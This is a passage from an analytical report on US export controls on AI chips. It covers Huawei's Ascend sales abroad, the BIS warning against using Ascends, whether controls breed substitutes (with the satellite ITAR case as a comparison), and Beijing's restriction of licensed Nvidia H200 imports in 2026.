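| Date | Place | Quantity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gulf and South-East Asia | A couple of thousand chips | Huawei made approaches but completed no deal |
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 chips | A deputy minister announced the plan, then withdrew the statement a day later |
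| June 2026 | Latin America | None given | Huawei said it was considering deployment |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips | Huawei submitted its bid |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | Undecided | The government was weighing a purchase, with nothing signed |
| November 2026 | Overseas cloud customers | Not published | Huawei began renting out Ascend 950 clusters |

In 2025, Huawei offered foreign buyers only its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs. By August 2026, it was offering Egypt 1,408 of the better 950DTs. This is some evidence that supply has improved, but the offer was for less than half a percent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A successful bid would have shown that Huawei could deliver a small system, which is much easier than equipping a large cloud company.

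Malaysia's purchase could be larger. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project. If a 910C costs about $37,000, the price Huawei was quoting for a 950DT in September, the whole budget would buy roughly 13,000 chips. The real number would be lower, because the project must also pay for buildings, networks and staff.

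State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which should keep sensitive government information inside the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. A person familiar with the government's discussions described the choice of chips as purely commercial (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). That description would suit a government that wanted to avoid taking sides.

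Renting could spread Huawei's computing power faster than selling chips, because customers don't need their own building or engineers to maintain the hardware. Huawei says its rental service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Foreign customers have had only days to test these claims. The launch is also only weak evidence that many Ascend chips have left China, because Huawei could serve many foreign customers from data centres there.

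### The warning about using Ascends

BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips on 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The warning rests on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, use, service or otherwise deal in an item if they know someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. A company could therefore break US law by using an Ascend chip in Kuala Lumpur, even if it had bought nothing from the United States.

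BIS reasons that Chinese companies probably used American technology or equipment to design or make the chips, so they probably needed a US licence, and making the chips without one probably broke the rules. In BIS's view, anyone who uses the chips after reading its warning can no longer plausibly claim not to know about the problem.

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, and Peddie's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend* described the warning in much the same terms. BIS then removed the reference to the whole world. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says instead that using the chips "risks violating" the controls and may lead to enforcement.

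The softer wording matters more for diplomacy than for law. It allows that a particular chip may be lawful, as some are. The original Ascend 910, which Huawei bought legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020, falls outside the warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. BIS still presumes a violation for newer Chinese chips that meet the thresholds in its control list. The Ascend 950 came later than the models BIS named, but it exceeds those thresholds too.

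China's commerce ministry accused the United States of bullying and warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A bank with branches in New York and Shanghai could then face legal trouble in the United States for financing an Ascend data centre and in China for refusing to.

The Malaysian deputy minister withdrew the 3,000-chip announcement a week after the American warning. The timing suggests that the warning had some effect, though the minister's office did not explain the decision. According to Stan, no government had openly defied the guidance by September 2026.

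Like the foreign direct product rule, the threat works best against companies that depend on the United States. Telekom Malaysia, for example, may later want American chips, software or bank loans. Washington therefore has a harder time controlling Huawei's Ascend chips inside China than in most of the countries where Huawei wants to sell them.

### Did limits drive buyers to Huawei?

When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, welcomed the decision. "If we stop participating in a market, someone else will step in," he said, naming Huawei as a company already expanding where American firms had pulled back. By this argument, limiting chip sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia or Malaysia would protect nothing, because those countries would build on Chinese technology instead.

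The largest known purchases since then are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought American chips when they could. Egypt announced its Nvidia centre after Washington made a rival offer. Lee found dozens of agreements between Gulf states and Chinese technology companies since 2018, but many concerned surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime, about a seventh of the value of the Blackwell chips that G42 alone could buy.

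These cases cannot show what the same buyers would have done under strict limits, because Washington never enforced the rule. Huawei's production is better evidence. Matching 35,000 B300s in 4-bit arithmetic would take about 236,000 Ascend 950DTs, almost three-quarters of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could not have supplied both G42 and Humain on that scale, even if it had sent nothing to Chinese customers. Strict limits would probably have left Gulf companies with less computing power in 2026, and China could have made up only a small part of the difference.

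Malaysia fits the argument less well. Its government was leaning towards Huawei in September 2026, when BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, so the choice was not simply a response to a ban. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that the government wanted more control over national data. Fear of future American restrictions may also have played a part, because a buyer who expects to lose access to American chips has reason to find another supplier early.

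The restrictions of November 2026, which put Malaysian and Brazilian cloud companies at a disadvantage to American ones, will be a better test of the argument. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) had reported Huawei's interest in the region five months earlier. If Telekom Malaysia or a Brazilian company now signs a large contract with Huawei, the argument will look stronger. Huawei launched its overseas rental service 11 days after the rule took effect, but this doesn't support the argument because Huawei had announced the timetable in September.

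The argument is also stronger if Washington cares about influence as well as computing power. Adeli points out that the company that supplies a government's AI chips may also supply software, maintenance and later generations of hardware. Two thousand Huawei Ascend chips in Cairo would hardly change the global distribution of computing power, but they could tie Egyptian ministries to the company for years.

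### What an adequate substitute would need

A foreign cloud running Huawei's Ascend chips would do little for China, the main target of the controls, because the chips come from the same Chinese factories wherever Huawei installs them. If Huawei sent 10,000 of them to Malaysia and rented them back to a Chinese developer, China would have no more computing power than if the chips had stayed home. As long as Chinese customers are short of chips, large exports would make their shortage worse. A foreign cloud could add to China's supply only if it used chips that China could not make or buy for itself, and today those are mostly American.

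For another controlled country, such as Russia, a Huawei cloud could be a real foreign source. Six conditions would have to hold.

| Condition | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Chips beyond US control | In part. American companies cannot stop Huawei's supply directly, but BIS can threaten foreign users. |
| Enough memory | No, for large systems. Chips with slower memory can do some of the work. |
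| Enough chips to export | Only for small orders. |
| A competitive price | No, unless Huawei or the Chinese government subsidises the sale. |
| Usable software | In part. Ascends run many models, but with more effort than Nvidia's chips. |
| A willing host government | Unproven outside China. |

Adeli expects Huawei to be cheaper than any American alternative in Egypt. At the prices Huawei quoted in September, the 950DT cost more per unit of computing power than the B300, so Huawei would probably have to accept a smaller profit or a loss to bid low. It might do this to win a first foreign customer, but subsidising hundreds of thousands of chips would cost far more than subsidising 2,000. Huawei's price would also have to fall quickly to stay competitive, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per chip to grow from about seven times to 17.5 times by 2027.

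The software gap matters more to foreign customers than to Chinese ones. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek, and a company in Cairo or São Paulo that lacks DeepSeek's expertise could need the same help. Renting computing power makes the gap easier to manage, since Huawei's staff can maintain the machines and prepare common models in advance. A customer that only wants to run a popular open model may never need to use the chip's software directly.

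Malaysia would risk much more by renting Huawei's Ascend chips to a sanctioned Russian company than by using a few thousand of them for its own ministries. It has many data centres full of Nvidia chips, and BIS has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion of its controls. A government with no hope of getting American chips would have less reason to refuse the Russian company, and Huawei could also serve that company from China without involving a third country.

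Russia could therefore adequately replace American computing power for modest work sooner than for frontier training. A system the size of the one Huawei offered Egypt could analyse images or run a medium-sized model for government offices. Training a model to compete with the best would take at least tens of thousands of chips, which Huawei would have to divert from Chinese developers already waiting for them.

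## Do controls create the substitutes that later defeat them?

The chip controls have helped Chinese chipmakers win customers, but China was trying to replace foreign chips years before the controls began in October 2022. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many chips those companies can make. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, Beijing held back most of the imports, so lifting the control did little to restore Nvidia's position.

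### How a control could build up a competitor

The argument has four steps:

1. The control removes the foreign competitor. A Chinese cloud company that would have bought 10,000 Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's or go without.
2. Local chipmakers can count on a market. They can expand before their chips are as good as foreign ones, and their customers help them find faults in the software.
3. The government finds it easier to justify subsidies, because everyone can now see the danger of relying on imports.
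4. The exporter loses revenue that it would have spent on research, so its lead shrinks.

CSIS emphasizes the second step most. For decades, the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign ones were better. Once those companies feared losing access to foreign chips, they had their own reason to buy Chinese ones.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the same case for years. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he said Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the market is "a disservice to our country". Nvidia stood to gain from a change of policy, and the 95 percent is Huang's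 own figure.

The argument is strongest over the long term. A ban might keep a Chinese developer from buying good chips for three years, but any programs the developer rewrites for Huawei's Ascend chips in that time will still run on them afterwards. Huawei also keeps the experience and profits it gains during the ban. Washington would have less to threaten China with in a later dispute.

The fourth step is weak for Nvidia at present. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion. If Nvidia spends a tenth of its revenue on research, losing sales on that scale would cut its research budget by $5 billion. But while AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips China would have bought.

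### Why a guaranteed market may not be enough

Orders do little for Huawei if it can't fill them, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory already keeps its output far below what it could otherwise make.

Controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on the inputs for making chips restrict its supply. As long as supply is the tighter limit, the extra demand mostly leads to longer waits and higher prices. Huawei can spend the added profits on research, but they don't give it the memory it lacks.

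Controls on inputs can also encourage substitutes, because a Chinese factory that can't buy an American etching tool has to try a Chinese one. The reply to Huang therefore depends on how long tools and memory remain hard to replace. CSIS says the tool controls have effectively kept China from going beyond 7-nanometre chips in the near term, but warns that any advantage may not last.

### Satellites, 1999 to 2014

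American satellite makers had a similar dispute with their government a generation earlier. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Congress was alarmed by reports that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had given China useful technical knowledge while helping to investigate failed launches. In October 1998, it ordered that commercial satellites and their parts be moved from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's stricter munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change took effect in March 1999. That May, a congressional report concluded that both companies had given China such knowledge.

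A single American part could bring a foreign satellite under the munitions rules. A European company that used one needed American permission to launch the satellite on a Chinese rocket, and in practice could not get it. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts and marketing them as "ITAR-free". A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6, in 2005. China also began selling its own complete satellites. It launched one for Nigeria in 2007, but the satellite failed the following year.

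Ryan Zelnio wrote in The Space Review in 2006 that American makers' average share of the commercial market fell from 83 percent before the transfer to the State Department to 50 percent afterwards. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales.

The controls probably caused only part of this decline. Operators around the world ordered about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a fall of 33 percentage points comes to six or seven satellites a year. Chinese rockets launched fewer than a dozen ITAR-free satellites in the decade after 2005. Most of the lost orders must have gone to ordinary foreign satellites, many of which still contained American parts.

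American companies may also have lost some of those orders because the controls made customers wait for licences and limited what engineers could tell them. But the telecoms boom collapsed soon after 1999, and European makers had been improving for years with government support. Loral was also among the leading sellers again by about 2010, before the United States relaxed the rules.

Thales Alenia's ITAR-free satellites were less foreign than the company had believed, because they included parts from the American supplier Aeroflex. In 2013, Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty for export violations that included selling controlled parts without the right licences. Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

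In 2012, the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could return to the Commerce Department's rules without harming national security. In January 2013, Congress restored the president's power to move them, and most moved in 2014. The law still banned exports to China, however, so we cannot tell from the reform whether Chinese customers would have gone back to American satellites.

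The satellite controls sent buyers to European companies that could already supply satellites, whereas the chip controls send buyers to Huawei, which still has to learn to make enough good chips. The satellite case therefore shows that controls can quickly cost an exporter sales when a capable competitor exists, but it is weaker evidence that controls can create one.

### China before and after October 2022

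China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and soon after announced Made in China 2025, a plan to strengthen its advanced industries. CSIS estimates that $150 billion in public money has gone into the chip effort. The government wanted Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30 percent.

The fullest figures on recent AI chip sales come from the market research firm IDC, in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The table compares them with Huang's figure and an estimate for 2025 by the brokerage Bernstein.

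| Measure | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New money for the national chip fund | 139 billion yuan (2014); 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | 10–15% | 25% in 2024; 35% in 2025 |
| Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | About 95%, according to Huang | About 40% in 2025 (Bernstein); 34% in the first half of 2026 (IDC) |
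| Huawei's AI chips | First Ascend 910 released in 2019 | 572,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (IDC) |

The controls cannot have caused the 2014 fund, the 70 percent target or Huawei's decision to design AI chips, but they may explain some of the later increase in subsidies. The second round of the chip fund was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been 300 billion yuan, which is 44 billion yuan (about $6 billion) less than it actually was. Two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, but much of the third would probably have existed without the controls.

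The United States cut Huawei off from important chips and technology in 2019 and 2020, so some of the investment before October 2022 was a response to earlier American controls. The period before 2018, when China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily, is therefore a better baseline than the period before October 2022.

The controls did not cause every change that came after October 2022. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the October controls were in force for less than three months of that year. To cause the whole fall, they would have had to cut output in the last quarter by almost 40 percent.

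The shift in sales of AI chips is easier to attribute to the controls. After eight years of subsidies, Chinese customers were still buying mostly Nvidia chips when the controls began. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, about 530,000 (44 percent) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 272,000, about half as much. Nine of the 11 Chinese companies IDC tracks also increased their shipments, with Alibaba's chip unit T-Head reaching 7 percent of the market and Cambricon 5 percent.

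These market shares are based on the number of chips, not their computing power. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent or whether they included its best chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Bernstein had forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8 percent in 2026. IDC's figures imply a market of about 2 million chips in the first half. To reach Bernstein's forecast by the same measure, Chinese customers would have to take more than 6 million chips in the second half, even if none came from Nvidia, so the two firms probably counted different things.

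Beijing's own instructions also moved sales to Chinese companies. In 2024, the government reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The controls may have prompted the order, or they may have made companies more willing to obey one that officials wanted anyway.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing Chinese companies' sales of the types of tools that BIS restricted in October 2022 with their sales of similar tools that it left alone. If the controls were the main cause, sales of the restricted types should have risen faster. The comparison might still understate the effect, because factory owners who fear future controls may replace both types with Chinese tools. CSIS reports that companies have been switching to Chinese versions of older, uncontrolled chips partly for this reason.

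Chinese government budgets and plans from before the controls would help show which subsidies were already coming. Purchasing records would also help if they showed whether a company switched after losing a foreign supplier or after the government ordered it to. The most direct test would be to lift a control and let Chinese companies buy whatever they preferred. The H200 could have provided that test if Beijing had allowed the imports.

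### The H200 decision

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the US government halted exports of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China in April 2025, then said three months later that they could resume. Chinese customers therefore already knew that the US could withdraw permission quickly.

In December 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Chinese competition was part of the reason. That month, Bloomberg reported that White House officials considered Huawei's best system comparable to Nvidia's and thought Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

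That was an informal finding of foreign availability, and it greatly overstated Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, mostly with stockpiled foreign memory. If officials relied on the higher figure, they thought Huawei could meet far more of China's demand than it could.

The January 2026 rule did not use Chinese competition as a justification. BIS wrote instead of maintaining American technological superiority. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to meet both performance limits:

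| Chip | TPP (limit: below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit: below 6,500 gigabytes a second) | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip falls just within the limits, which suggests that BIS chose them to fit particular products. To qualify, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, so Nvidia could not design a new one for China just below the limits.

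The rule capped shipments of each product to China at 50 percent of shipments to American customers. If American customers had received 800,000 H200s, for example, Nvidia could send China at most 400,000. The cap made it harder for China to get more of these chips than the United States, but the limit rose as American customers received more.

Nvidia also had to bring its H200 chips to the United States before exporting them to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new policy covered only exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. Once the chips arrived, an independent laboratory tested samples and the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff on a chip valued at $25,000 would be $6,250.

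### Beijing holds back the chips

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the number of chips delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. CSIS reports that the Chinese government had been encouraging companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary.

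In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese chips for running finished models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. As a result, many were in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

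Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Small numbers had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips. Earlier sales are unlikely to explain the gap, because Kessler said in July that hardly any of the chips had reached even Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the reported figure may be too high.

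On 17 November, the day after BIS announced its rule on remote access, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

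### Did lifting the control reverse the substitution?

Nvidia's H200 sales never came close to restoring its old position. Even if they had continued at $2.4 billion a quarter, they would have totaled less than $10 billion a year, a fifth of the market Huang described.

Chinese companies' preferences do not explain this. By the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Companies content with Chinese chips would have had little reason to pay such prices for H200s or to order the weaker cards.

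After the United States relaxed its export control, Chinese buyers were ready to return to Nvidia, but their own government limited how far they could. This is good evidence that Washington cannot reverse substitution just by issuing licences, but much weaker evidence that Chinese chips had made the H200 unnecessary.

Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing would not have restricted Nvidia without the earlier American controls. China had been promoting its own chips since 2014 and still let Nvidia dominate the market until 2022. Beijing restricted Nvidia chips only after Washington had shown it could cut off the supply. On this view, Washington relaxed its controls too late, and the conditions it attached reminded Chinese officials how easily it could tighten them again.

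The sequence fits that view, but other things had also changed. In 2022, Huawei could not have replaced much of what Nvidia sold, so blocking imports would have hurt Chinese companies far more. AI had also become much more important to the government. Beijing might eventually have protected Huawei even without American controls, because governments often protect an industry once it can supply part of the home market.

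The episode involved only a conditional licence for one older chip, and a permanent, unconditional relaxation might have had a different result, though Beijing would still have had reason to protect its chipmakers. Beijing gave up a large short-term gain in computing power to keep customers for Chinese chips. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had entered the mainland, they would have added roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's expected output for all of 2026.

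### When a substitute is only a protected one

A large market share shows that a chip is useful enough to buy, but not that it matches the one it replaced, because customers may have had no better choice. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of China's market while Nvidia still led in the most demanding work.

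On the unofficial market, an H200 with its share of a server cost about 750,000 yuan, three times what Huawei was quoting for an Ascend 950DT card in September. The server accounts for some of that gap, and the H200 has about twice the total processing performance (TPP). Even so, some customers were willing to pay far more for an American chip that officials discouraged them from buying.

Beijing's rules support the same conclusion. Officials told companies to use Chinese chips for running finished models but made exceptions for training, presumably because they thought the chips were good enough for the first job but not yet for the second. Analysts told ABC News that the Ascend 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, but the companies' purchases suggest that they cared more about other measures.

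A protected substitute can still defeat a control if the armed forces' needs are modest, even if commercial laboratories would prefer a different chip. Protection can also give a chipmaker the revenue and experience to make better products later. Chinese companies would then have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if both governments allowed it.

Sales outside China would be better evidence of the quality of Huawei's Ascend chips than sales inside it, because most foreign customers can also buy Nvidia's. American warnings about using Ascends discourage some of these customers, and Huawei might subsidise its prices to win others. But if many foreign companies paid full price for Ascends while they could still get Nvidia chips, Huawei's protection from competition in China could not explain their choice.
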